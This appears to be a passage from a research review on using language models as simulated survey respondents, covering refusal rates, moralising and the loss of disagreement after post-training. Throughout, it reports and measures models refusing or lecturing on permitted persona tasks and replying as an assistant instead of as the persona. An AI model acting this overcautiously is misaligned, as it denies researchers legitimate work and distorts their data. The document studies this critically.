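Lyman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how post-training affects refusals. They compared six open base models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI with their post-trained versions. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models because the companies don't release the base versions.

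Each prompt in their Study 1 gave a first-person identity and an attitude towards a group, for example a gay person who dislikes straight people. The prompt ended where the person would give an opinion of that group. There were 450 combinations of identity, group and attitude (like, dislike or neither). The identities covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and political party, with favourite colour as a harmless control.

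Base models received the unfinished sentence alone. Post-trained models received it in three forms: alone, with a request to complete it, and with a longer request to complete it "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant".

Base models refused about 2% of the time, and post-trained models up to ten times as often. One refusal read, "I cannot provide a response that promotes discriminatory or racist beliefs." Moralising was a bigger problem than outright refusal. When the models were given only the bare sentence, about 40% of the post-trained replies moralised, compared with about 1% of the base replies. A researcher who counted only refusals would have accepted as data a reply that praised the user for respecting people of Asian descent and then warned against reducing a whole group to a single statement.

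Post-trained models also replied as an AI assistant instead of as the person they were asked to simulate. This happened in about two-thirds of replies without the longer instruction and almost a quarter with it, compared with less than 1% for base models. But refusals became more common as the instructions got longer. Lyman and colleagues suggest that a model told not to add commentary refuses instead. Even so, they judged that the longest prompt produced replies closest to the base models', and they used it to compare the content of the answers.

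Post-trained models still gave an opinion in over 70% of replies to that prompt, but base models did so over 13 percentage points more often. Nearly 80% of the base models' replies were consistent with the attitude in the prompt, almost 20 points more than for post-trained models. The gap was widest when the persona disliked the group. It was much smaller when the persona liked the group, and when the persona was neutral, post-trained models were slightly more likely to give an opinion and to keep to the persona's attitude.

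Negative opinions largely disappeared after post-training. A third of the prompts described a persona that disliked the group. About a third of base model replies were negative about the group, compared with about 9% of post-trained model replies. Even if all of that 9% came from personas that disliked the group, the replies for roughly three in four such personas left out the dislike. In a survey about prejudice, that would be a much larger error than a 20% refusal rate, and harder to notice.

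Three of the results are odd if post-training simply makes models wary of sensitive topics:

- On political party, post-trained and base models were about equally likely to give an opinion and to keep to the persona's attitude.
- Favourite colour produced some of the largest gaps. Post-trained models were much less likely to offer an opinion about people whose favourite colour is orange, for instance.
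- When Lyman and colleagues kept the same personas but asked about cargo shorts, the gaps nearly closed, and post-trained models were slightly more likely than base models to offer an opinion.

One explanation for the colour result is that the models had learned to avoid judging any group of people, even a trivial one. That habit would not apply to objects such as cargo shorts. This doesn't explain why party was an exception. Perhaps hostility between parties is so common in ordinary writing that models treat it as normal. Lyman and colleagues explain the cargo shorts result differently. They say that the persona's background gives no hint of what the person thinks of shorts, and that earlier research found post-trained models handle unexpected combinations of traits and attitudes better.

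### A similar task with almost no refusals

In Study 2, Lyman and colleagues asked the same 12 models to list four words describing each party, a task taken from Argyle and colleagues. They gave the models a persona for each of 1,322 human respondents, based on the person's ideology, party, socio-economic status, age and gender. Base and post-trained models both refused less than 0.1% of the time.

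Instead of refusing, many models failed to give just the four words requested. Google's Gemma 2 9B usually wrote only one word, and the researchers dropped both versions of the model. Most base models wrote the four words and then kept going, sometimes repeating the persona's background until they reached the length limit. The post-trained version of Mixtral, another Mistral AI model, added a sentence of commentary to each word. The researchers had to use GPT-4o to extract the first four words from every reply before they could compare them.

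Post-trained models generally followed the format better than base models. Their words were also more positive, less negative and less extreme, and mentioned social groups less often. The drop in group references brought them closer to the human lists, but the drop in extremity moved them further away. Post-training also overcorrected the tone of the base models, which had been more negative and less positive than the human lists.

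The human respondents also used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. Base models reproduced this difference, while post-trained models greatly reduced it. A developer might consider this fairer, but a pollster using the post-trained models would overstate how alike the public thinks the two parties are. The pollster could not detect this error from the refusal rate, which was near zero.

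### Why the two studies differ so much

Both studies asked the same models about attitudes to social groups in the United States, yet refusals went from as much as 20% to practically none. Several things changed between them:

- Study 1 often had the persona dislike a race, religion or sexuality. Study 2 asked only about the two parties, and party was the topic on which post-training had made the least difference to whether models gave an opinion.
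- In Study 1, post-trained models read "I am" followed by an identity, which could look like a user describing himself. In Study 2, they read "You are" and an instruction to continue as that person.
- Study 1 asked for an opinion in free text, which left room for a lecture. Study 2 told post-trained models to respond only with a list of four words.
- Study 2 asked which words typically describe a party's supporters, which a model can treat as a question about common usage.

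Lyman and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. The topic and the wording of the persona probably both affect the refusal rate. The comparison does show that a model has no single refusal rate that a researcher could look up and apply to a new survey.

### Tasks, answer formats and newer models

In one experiment, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 16 open models how a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability status would label a piece of text, and varied the task, persona and wording. On average, the models refused 1.37% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.64% when rating politeness and 14.68% when rating offensiveness. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. These are labelling tasks, so the rates do not carry over to polls,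 but the four factors may rank in the same order there.

Adding a persona often raised the refusal rate. On the offensiveness task, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B refused none of the prompts without a persona but 17.27% of those that asked how a particular kind of person would rate the text.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also report that models refuse more when they can answer freely, but their figures show that this depends on the model. A third of the prompts allowed free text, a third asked for only a label, and a third asked for only a label from a given list. Qwen1.5-32B refused 51.98% of the free-text prompts but only 17.27% of all prompts, so practically all its refusals were to free-text prompts. The same was true of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 2 13B, however, refused 74.29% of the free-text prompts and 87.36% of all prompts, so it must have refused more often when the prompt restricted its answer.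 Requiring a choice from a list can therefore reduce refusals in one model and increase them in another.

Newer models refused far less in the Llama and Qwen families, but more in Google's Gemma family. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate fell from 87.36% for Llama 2 13B to 23.45% for Llama 3 8B, 6.12% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10% for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen2.5-32B never refused. Gemma's rate rose from 0.19% for the first 7B model to 13.18% for Gemma 2 9B. The models also differ in size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of generation.

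The language of the prompt can matter as much as its wording. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. Researchers who simulate a country's public in its own language can't assume that a test in English will predict the refusal rate in that language.

### Rates for models from 2025 and 2026

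Recent models rarely refuse to write about politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave models writing tasks on issues in the Swedish election and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the results, counting refusals separately from neutral text. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek, with GPT at 0.2% and Claude at 0.9%.

Models refused slightly more often when asked to argue for one political side. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 1% of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more often, 20.8% of the time, when Wightman and colleagues asked for its own answers to survey questions, which fits Anthropic's policy of professional reticence. GPT-5.5 also refused the survey questions more often, at 4.6%, though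 the difference was smaller. DeepSeek's V4 model did not follow this pattern, refusing only 1.2% of the survey prompts.

Timoneda's higher rates come partly from his broader definition. He ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT took a position on abortion with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma never did. Claude took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. All six systems did adapt to the user's view on a harmless topic, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

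In Timoneda's conversations, the political identity belonged to the user, not to a persona. But if a model treats a first-person backstory as a description of the user, a silicon sample could show the same pattern, with answers for some political groups and refusals for others.

None of these four 2026 studies asked the model to play a survey respondent, so their refusal rates cannot be used as estimates for a silicon sample. Persona results from slightly older models suggest that refusals may now be rare: under 0.1% in Lyman and colleagues' second study, none from GPT-4o-mini on cultural norms, and none from any model except Llama-3.1-8B in *Behavioral Coherence*. But in other tests, changing the topic or using a different label for the same group raised the rate. A pilot run with the actual questions and personas would be an inexpensive way to check it.

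In the table below, "no choice" and "no position" include neutral and balanced replies. The other rates measure refusals as each study defined them.

| Study | Model | Task | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | US poll questions, no persona | Questions | 77.9% unanswered |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | GPT-4 | Political Compass, no persona | Questions | 84% no position |
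| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4, two versions | Political Compass, no persona, choice not forced | Questions | 100% no choice |
| Luz de Araujo and Roth | GPT-4 | Attitude questionnaires as political figures | Prompts for each persona | 22.82% to 97.85% |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Rating offensiveness with a persona | Prompts | 87.36% |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Rating offensiveness with a persona | Prompts | 0.10% |
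| Lyman and colleagues, Study 1 | Six base models | Opinion of a social group | Prompts | About 2% |
| Lyman and colleagues, Study 1 | Six post-trained models | Opinion of a social group | Prompts | Up to about 20% |
| Lyman and colleagues, Study 2 | The same 12 models | Four words about a party, with a persona | Prompts | Under 0.1% |
| *Behavioral Coherence* | Llama-3.1-8B | Abortion-stigma survey with a persona | Personas in each run | 8.3% to 10.2% |
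| Wightman and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | European Social Survey, no persona | Prompts | 4.6% |
| Wightman and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | European Social Survey, no persona | Prompts | 20.8% |
| *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | GPT-5.5 | Arguing one political side | Prompts | 1% |
| *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | Claude Opus 4.7 | Arguing one political side | Prompts | 3% |
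| *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* | Six models | Writing about Swedish election issues | Replies | 0.1% to 2.9% |
| Timoneda | Claude | Abortion question from strongly conservative users | Conversations | 65% no position |

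## How refusals remove people and questions from a simulated survey

A model that refuses 10% of personas can leave a simulated poll almost unchanged or make it badly wrong, depending on which personas it refuses. Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem in human surveys. Nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who don't answer differ from those who do, is

bias = r × (M_a − M_r),

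where r is the share of the sample that gave no answer, M_a is the mean of those who answered, and M_r is the mean that the others would have had. For a yes-or-no question, the mean is simply the share saying yes. The full sample's mean is (1 − r) × M_a + r × M_r, and subtracting this from M_a gives the formula.

Suppose a model refuses to answer a question about a wealth tax for 10% of personas, and half of the rest support the tax. If the refused personas would also have split evenly, the bias is 0. If 90% of them would have supported the tax, the poll shows 50% support instead of 54%, a bias of 0.10 × (50 − 90) = −4 points. This is why the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) warns against treating the response rate as a measure of quality. A lower response rate increases the potential for bias, but the bias also depends on how much the missing people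 differ from those who answered.

M_r is harder to define for personas than for people. Someone who hangs up on a pollster still has an opinion, but a persona has only the answers a model writes for it. M_r could therefore mean what the model would have answered if it hadn't refused, or what real people with those traits would have answered. The second meaning is the useful one for measuring public opinion. It is also easy to calculate when each persona copies a real survey respondent, as Argyle and colleagues did, because that person's answer is on file. A researcher can drop from the human data everyone for whom the model refused to answer, then recalculate the result. Any change comes from the refusals alone, not from errors in the model's other answers.

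### Which personas Llama-3.1-8B refused

In *Behavioral Coherence*, Anika Sharma and four colleagues break down refusals by persona in detail. Their abortion-stigma survey used a 20-item scale from an earlier clinic study and 627 personas matched to the demographics of the American women in that study. GPT-5.4 and three other models never refused. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8 to 10% of the personas in each of the three runs, and refused 107 of the 627 (17.1%) at least once.

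The counts imply that the model refused 60 personas once, 30 twice and 17 in all three runs. If every persona had faced the same chance of refusal, fewer than one would have met a refusal every time. The model's refusals were therefore tied to particular personas, and the rates varied widely between groups:

| Trait | Group refused most often | Group refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Education | No high school diploma, 61.2% | Some college, 4.2% |
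| Race or ethnicity | "Other", 75.0% | White, 8.1% |
| Age | 15 to 18, 60.0% | 19 to 24, 6.6% |
| Religiosity | Very religious, 42.6% | Somewhat religious, 7.8% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model refused most often for personas with several signs of social vulnerability: being young, less educated, more religious and non-White. That fits much of the data, but the model also refused 34.2% of personas aged 40 or over, 24.0% of those who were not at all religious and 17.3% of college graduates. For all four traits, the group with the lowest refusal rate was also the largest group in the sample. The model may have refused more often for less common profiles as well as vulnerable ones.

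Age and education overlap, because Sharma and colleagues allowed at most 7 of the 35 teenage personas to have any college education. The model also cited the involvement of a minor in some refusals. But even if all 21 refused teenagers had a high school education or less, the model would still have refused at least 36% of the adults at that level, so age can't explain most of the difference in refusals between education levels.

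The other two common reasons given for refusing were that the model could not promote or condone abortion and that the answer options were stigmatizing. None of the three is the familiar statement that an AI has no personal opinions. The scale gives little reason for that reply because it measures experience more than opinion, with items such as whether the woman felt guilty, worried about gossip or talked to someone close to her. These results are evidence that refusal rates can vary widely across personas, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would refuse to give a persona's view on abortion law.

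### How much the overall result changes

If a researcher discards all 107 personas that Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once, the number without a high school diploma falls from 49 to 19, or from 7.8% to 3.7% of the sample. The counts come from the abortion-stigma study, but the support figures below are hypothetical and assume the survey asked about a policy that is more popular among less educated people.

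| Education | All personas | Personas left | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 49 | 19 | 70% |
| High school diploma | 115 | 75 | 55% |
| Some college | 330 | 316 | 45% |
| College degree | 133 | 110 | 30% |
| Total | 627 | 520 | |

Support would be 45.6% among all 627 personas and 44.2% among the 520 that remain. The refused personas make up 17.1% of the sample and would have had 52.5% support, so the formula gives the same difference, a bias of 0.171 × (44.2 − 52.5), or −1.4 points. The bias is small because the group with the highest refusal rate was small. The model also refused 23 graduates. Their support was low, so losing them partly offsets the loss of supporters at the other end of the education scale.

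A researcher who knew nothing about the 107 missing personas could say only that support in the full sample was between 36.6%, if all of them opposed the policy, and 53.7%, if all of them favoured it.

In a human poll of 627 people, a bias of 1.4 points would be hidden by the usual margin of error of about 4 points either way. But simulated respondents are cheap, and a researcher might run a hundred times as many. That would reduce the margin of error to about 0.4 points and leave the bias at 1.4, so the wrong figure would look more precise.

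The losses matter more for studies of smaller groups. An estimate of 70% support has a margin of error of about 13 points with 49 personas and about 21 points with 19. Only 14 of the 35 teenagers and 10 of the 40 personas in the "Other" race category would remain.

Sharma and colleagues lost far fewer personas than this. They dropped the 17 that the model refused in all three runs, and kept the 90 that it refused in only some runs by averaging their valid runs. This left 610 personas to analyse. In the hypothetical poll, losing 17 personas would change total support by at most 0.7 points, even if none of them had a diploma.

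A high refusal rate can leave the mix of groups almost unchanged. In the labelling tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, models rating politeness and offensiveness refused an average of 14.7% of prompts with a Black persona and 12.3% with a white one. The rates were 8.3% for Muslim personas, 5.6% for Christian ones and 4.3% for men, so naming a race seems to have affected refusals more than which race was named. In a sample with 14% Black and 86% white personas, these rates would remove almost 13% of the answers but lower the Black share only to 13.7%. Personas affected refusals less in more capable models.

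### When refusals depend on the answer

In the hypothetical poll, education was the only link between refusals and opinions. The bias is harder to correct when a model is more willing to give some answers than others. In the first study by Lyman and colleagues, for instance, post-trained models gave opinions less often than base models, and the gap was largest when the persona disliked a social group. A survey of prejudice that used post-trained models would disproportionately lose prejudiced respondents.

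Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, found a political version of this problem in GPT-3.5. A simulated user introduced himself or herself and then made a request, such as asking for an argument in favour of nationalising all major industries. The model refused more often when the request conflicted with the user's politics:

| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
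| Right-leaning request | 44% refused | 76% refused |
| Left-leaning request | 68% refused | 40% refused |

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and used GPT-4o only to write the requests and label replies as refusals, but Lyman and colleagues cite the work as a finding about GPT-4. The refusal rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because Li and colleagues ran trials with 22 users and kept only the requests that the model refused for some users and not for others. They also counted a polite change of subject as a refusal.

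ChatGPT wrote the introductions, five for each group, so they may be closer to stereotypes than to how real users describe themselves. GPT-3.5 tended to treat users who introduced themselves as fans of American football teams with conservative supporters more like conservatives. This suggests that a hobby added to make a backstory realistic could also change which questions the model refuses to answer.

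As in Timoneda's conversations, the identity belonged to the user, not to a simulated respondent, so the results matter for silicon sampling mainly when a chat model takes a first-person backstory for a description of the user. Suppose a sample has 100 conservatives and 100 liberals, and 20 people in each group hold the other side's view on some issue. If the model refused to state those views at the rates in the table, the sample would change as follows:

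| | Left-leaning answers | Right-leaning answers | Share disagreeing with their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, full sample | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Conservatives, after refusals | 6.4 | 44.8 | 12.5% |
| Liberals, full sample | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Liberals, after refusals | 48 | 4.8 | 9.1% |

The refusals remove almost half the answers but raise the overall share of left-leaning answers only from 50% to 52.3%. Within each group, the share of dissenters falls by well over a third. A researcher who looked only at the total would think the refusals had done little harm, but comparing the two groups would show a public more polarised than the real one.

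### Questions that drop out

One model's refusals can also remove a question for every model in a study. Wightman and colleagues wanted to compare ten models on the same items from the European Social Survey, so they excluded any item that at least one model refused in all 20 attempts. This removed eight of the 53 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused seven of those eight in every attempt, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's models answered every item at least once.

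Most of the excluded questions concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, and four were among those that people most often leave unanswered. One asks people to place themselves on a scale from left to right, and 14.9% of human respondents did not answer it. Another asks how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work, and 13.2% did not answer. Pollsters may care more about such questions than about most others. Without the left–right question, for example, a simulated survey loses a direct way to compare respondents on the left with those on the right.

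The exclusions also changed how closely the models appeared to agree with the public. Wightman and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the distance between a model's answer and each person's. Without the eight items, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell only from 0.746 to 0.745. The gap between them grew from 0.139 to 0.164, although neither model's answers had changed. Claude Opus 4.7 still refused 11.8% of the time on the remaining items.

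The bias formula cannot be used for a question that a model refuses for every persona, because the refused share is 1 and the mean among those who answered is undefined.

Scattered refusals can also remove whole respondents when an analysis needs many answers from each one. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model completed a personality questionnaire 15 times and refused 37 of the 1,500 items, or about 2.5%. The researchers scored a trait only if at least 14 of its 16 items had valid answers, and they excluded a questionnaire if any trait fell short. These rules excluded five of the 15 questionnaires, a third of the simulated respondents.

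### Human refusals and "don't know" answers

People also decline to answer survey questions, but their non-answers are useful data. When about one European in seven doesn't give a position on the left–right scale, a political party learns that many voters don't think of themselves in those terms or don't want to say. A model's refusal to answer the same question reflects its training, so the party would learn nothing about voters even if the model happened to refuse to answer as one persona in seven.

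Researchers who compare simulated and human surveys sometimes discard non-answers from both. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) excluded people who opted out of a question and simulated answers that couldn't be matched to an option, without filling in the gaps. It kept a question if at least 10% of the human answers and 10% of the simulated answers were valid, so a question with 90% unusable simulated answers could have counted as much as any other.

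Discarding the human "don't know" answers can make a simulation look better than it is. Suppose 40% of people support a proposal, 40% oppose it and 20% don't know, while the simulated respondents split evenly between support and opposition. If the researcher drops the "don't know" answers, the two results match. If the researcher keeps them, the total variation distance is 0.20, because the simulation assigns an opinion to the 20% of people who don't know.

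A researcher can better distinguish a persona's reticence from the model's refusal by offering each persona "don't know" and "prefer not to say" as answers and recording the model's refusals separately. The researcher can then count those answers as results and treat the refusals as missing data. The separation will be imperfect, since a model may learn to answer "don't know" instead of refusing openly.

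Official surveys have rules for missing answers that would also suit simulated surveys. US federal agencies must analyse nonresponse bias in surveys with response rates below 80%, according to the *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee* of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). The *Statistical Standards* of the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) require a similar analysis of any question in its surveys with many missing answers.

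Nonresponse bias is easier to check for in a simulation than in a real survey. *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* explains that the check typically requires a trusted outside source or detailed information about everyone the survey tried to reach. A researcher who writes the personas already has that information, including the education, age and religion of every persona the model refused to answer as. Breaking down refusals by trait takes little extra work and is much more informative than reporting a single refusal rate.

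### When reweighting or asking again repairs the loss

*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that survey researchers usually deal with people who don't take part by weighting those who do. In the education example, each of the 19 remaining personas without a diploma would count as 49/19, or about 2.6 personas, and each of the 75 with only a high school diploma as about 1.5. Total support would then return to 45.6%.

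Weighting fully corrects the error in that example because support depends only on education. In general, weighting works when the refused personas in each group would, on average, have answered like the others in that group. Statisticians call the missing answers in this case "missing at random", a confusing name because refusal rates may still differ greatly between groups.

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) compares two kinds of missing answers by deleting answers from a survey on disaster preparedness. In one test, the researchers deleted more answers from low-income and minority respondents, which weighting by income and race can in principle correct for. In another, they deleted more answers from people who were less prepared. Those answers are "missing not at random" because the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself.

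Weighting can't undo this second kind of loss. Suppose 70 of 100 personas without a diploma would support a policy, but the model refuses to answer as half of the supporters and only a tenth of the opponents. That leaves 35 supporters and 27 opponents, so measured support falls from 70% to 56%. Counting each of the remaining 62 as 1.6 personas restores the group's size but leaves support at 56%. For the same reason, the dissenting conservatives and liberals in the earlier example would stay underrepresented even after weighting by party.

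Weighting also needs enough remaining personas in each group. Ten personas standing in for 40 will give a noisy estimate, and a group with nobody left can't be weighted. In a simulation, researchers can instead create more personas of the missing kind, which is rarely possible in human surveys. At the refusal rate in the education example, they would need about 126 personas without a diploma to get answers from 49, the original number in that group. This avoids relying heavily on a few answers, but it still assumes that the personas lost to refusals would have answered like the others in their group.

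Asking again helps when refusals are partly a matter of chance. With three runs, Sharma and colleagues obtained at least one valid questionnaire from 90 of the 107 refused personas. But 20 attempts were not enough for the eight items that Wightman and colleagues had to exclude, so more attempts stop helping when a model refuses consistently.

Asking again after a refusal can also hide a bias without removing it. Suppose a persona would oppose a policy in 30% of runs and support it in the rest if the model never refused, but half of the opposing answers turn into refusals. Of every 100 runs, 15 then produce opposition, 70 support and 15 a refusal, so opposition makes up about 18% of the answers. If the researcher keeps asking until the model answers, the refusals disappear from the data, but opposition is still about 18% of the answers rather than 30%.

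Researchers could also have a second model fill in the missing answers, but a close match to the overall poll is weak evidence that it does this well. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* found that common measures, including total variation distance, are poor guides to the quality of filled-in answers, and recommends comparing the results with those of ordinary statistical methods. If the second model supplies answers mainly for the less educated personas, for instance, any difference between the models will look like an effect of education. Using the second model for every persona would avoid that problem, and could also recover a question that the first model always refuses.

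## How the answers are distorted when the model does reply

An answer that is blander or more typical than the real person's doesn't leave a gap in the data the way a refusal does. GPT-3.5 answered almost all the poll questions that Chen and colleagues asked it directly, but when researchers have used it to simulate the public, the simulated people have agreed with each other far more than real people do.

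### Too little disagreement

Evidence of this problem predates GPT-4's refusals. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Pew's respondents on 1,498 questions. Four were base models and five had further training. For each question, the researchers took the probability the model gave each listed answer, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to 100%. Refusal rates were low, in some cases only 1 or 2%, so missing answers can't explain the distortion in the remaining ones.

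One of the post-trained models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even on contentious subjects. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. To trace the source of these answers, the researchers took the real answers of each political group and exaggerated them until the most common option dominated. The model's answers resembled the exaggerated versions for liberals and moderates, so they reflected the majority views of those groups but not the disagreement within them.

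The change often described as a shift to the left took OpenAI's model further from both liberals and conservatives, though its match with conservatives fell more. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. The measure penalises a jump across the range of answers more than a move to the next answer. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to that company's base models, which suggests that post-training doesn't always have this effect.

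The researchers tried three kinds of persona prompt for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and counted whichever worked best on each question. Most models' answers moved only slightly closer to the groups' opinions, and the models still matched some groups better than others.

Political scientists found a similar loss of variety in GPT-3.5 with much more detailed personas. They copied the traits of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, including party and ideology, and asked how warmly each persona felt towards social and political groups on a scale from 0 to 100. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but this is a lenient test because a standard deviation here could be 20 points or more. The answers also varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups.

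Larger errors appeared in the regressions, which estimate how each trait is related to warmer or colder feelings when the other traits are held constant. Of the estimates from simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all the estimates, had the opposite sign. The simulated averages looked reasonable, but the data would have badly misled a researcher studying why people hold their opinions.

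Too little variety also spoils the planning of real surveys, which is one of the more cautious uses of silicon sampling. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people to interview to detect a change in hostility between the parties since 2012. For a 99% chance of detecting it, the number needed is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 2.33) × s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the size of the change. The human data had s = 31.4 and d = 7.8, which gives about 300 people. The simulated data had s = 16.1 and d = 12.5, and the team's own calculation from them gave 33. A survey of 33 real people would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the change.

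### Safe answers on sensitive subjects

*Random Silicon Sampling* gave GPT-3.5 a set of 5,441 personas, drawing each trait at random from its distribution among ANES respondents. Biden's share of the simulated vote averaged 57.4% over ten runs, very close to his 58.9% among the human respondents. But the model exaggerated party loyalty, with 99.96% of simulated Democrats voting for Biden and 99.22% of simulated Republicans voting for Trump.

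The personas also answered ten questions on other subjects. The researchers limited each reply to one token, roughly a short word or a number, which left no room to refuse or lecture. When asked whether growing racial diversity makes the United States a better or worse place to live, 90% of the personas chose "better". When asked whether a family is better off if the man works and the woman looks after the home, 96% chose "makes no difference".

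The pattern was stronger for some groups than others:

| | Human respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity makes the country better, White | 54% | 87% |
| Diversity makes the country better, Black | 55% | 98% |
| Approve of same-sex marriage, White | 70.4% | 77.5% |
| Approve of same-sex marriage, Black | 57.1% | 95.7% |

On same-sex marriage, approval was 13 points higher among White respondents than Black ones, but in the simulation it was 18 points higher among Black personas than White ones. Across all ten questions, the average mismatch was 0.63 for Black personas and 0.25 for White ones, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. It was 0.55 for Democrats and 0.26 for Republicans.

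The researchers speculate that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to be "harmless" on sensitive subjects, and that this training influenced its answers more than the persona did. The answers to the diversity question give this some support. Trump won about 43% of the vote in samples drawn in the same way, so even if everyone who did not choose "better" was a Trump voter, about three-quarters of his voters must have chosen "better".

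A concern for harmlessness explains other results less well. The answers did not bunch in the same way on gun regulation or income inequality, which are also politically charged, and on income inequality they closely matched human answers. The model may also have treated Black Americans as uniformly liberal, which would produce the same error on same-sex marriage without any special concern for harmlessness. The researchers could not test either explanation because they had no base version of GPT-3.5 to compare.

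Hu and colleagues found related weaknesses in much newer models. Even the best models did very poorly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs and on ratings of jokes, often worse than if they had guessed that people chose each answer equally often. Developers have obvious reasons to train models away from manipulation and conspiracy theories, but it is less clear why models should do badly on joke ratings. GPT-4.1 was an exception on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, scoring 61.9 out of 100, so it could still predict some unpopular views after post-training.

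### One viewpoint for every persona

In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at the reasons models give for a persona's answers. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 using 100 respondents and 16 questions on gender, politics and religion from the World Values Survey. The prompts required the models to choose from the listed answers.

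In one of their methods, the model first wrote claims for each trait separately, such as five that a man would make about the question and five that someone born in the 1950s would make. It then summarised the claims for each trait and used the summaries to choose an answer for a person with all the traits. The researchers read the claims and found that, for half the questions, the models' claims supported the same view whatever the trait. For example, they always favoured allowing a government to use video surveillance in public places.

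Even when a model generated a dissenting claim, its final answer did not always reflect it. One real respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model generated the claim that men might say boys benefit more because of what society expects of them. But its final answer for this man was "disagree", on the grounds that boys and girls deserve equal access.

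The "half the questions" figure describes the claims, not the final answers, and rests on the researchers' own reading. Another of their measurements is more encouraging, since answers differed between pairs of demographic groups in about 66% of cases. But their threshold was low. Moving one respondent in twenty to the next answer on the scale would count as a difference, so the models were responding to traits, but often only slightly.

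Yu and colleagues attribute certain fixed viewpoints to training on human feedback, but they did not test any base models, and the differences between subjects don't fit that explanation well. Repeated sampling produced varied claims on every religion question but on only 15% of the politics questions. A model trained mainly to be careful about sensitive subjects might be expected to be careful about religion too.

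More variety did not reliably make the answers more accurate. On gender questions, the claim-writing method brought GPT-4o-mini's overall distribution closer to the human one, but its answers matched the right individual 30% of the time, down from 40% with a plain persona prompt. On political questions, the method moved the distribution further from the human one. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference, and Hu and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from giving models more time to reason.

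### Post-training and divided opinion

The best evidence that post-training itself reduces disagreement comes from the 13 pairs of base and post-trained models that Hu and colleagues compared. They measured how divided people were on each question with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p log p / log n,

where p is the share choosing each answer and n is the number of answers. H is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when every answer is equally popular. The benefit of post-training fell almost in a straight line as H rose, with a correlation of −0.94, and it disappeared at about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24. Many of the questions that pollsters care most about divide people more evenly than that.

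Hu and colleagues then estimated how much the score fell because the models' predictions became narrower. Post-training lowered the entropy of the predictions by 0.11 on average, and each unit of lost entropy lowered the score by 15.6 points, for a loss of about 1.7 points. The other effects of post-training added about 6.5 points, perhaps because the models had become better at following instructions and using the description of the group. Overall, post-training raised the score by 4.7 points.

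The 6.5 points include any benefit from having the post-trained models state percentages, which the base models did not do. The estimate may also understate the loss in silicon sampling, where the model usually answers as one person at a time. When Hu and colleagues read post-trained models' answers from word probabilities instead, every model tested did much worse, and many scored far below zero. A model can apparently state percentages that show a divided public and still put nearly all its probability on one answer when it has to choose.

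Further training does not have to narrow a model's answers. Hu and colleagues also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for Meta's post-trained version. Centaur improved mainly on questions that divide people, while Meta's version improved mainly on questions where people agree. The choice of training data seems to matter more than whether a developer adds training at all.

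### An assistant playing the respondent

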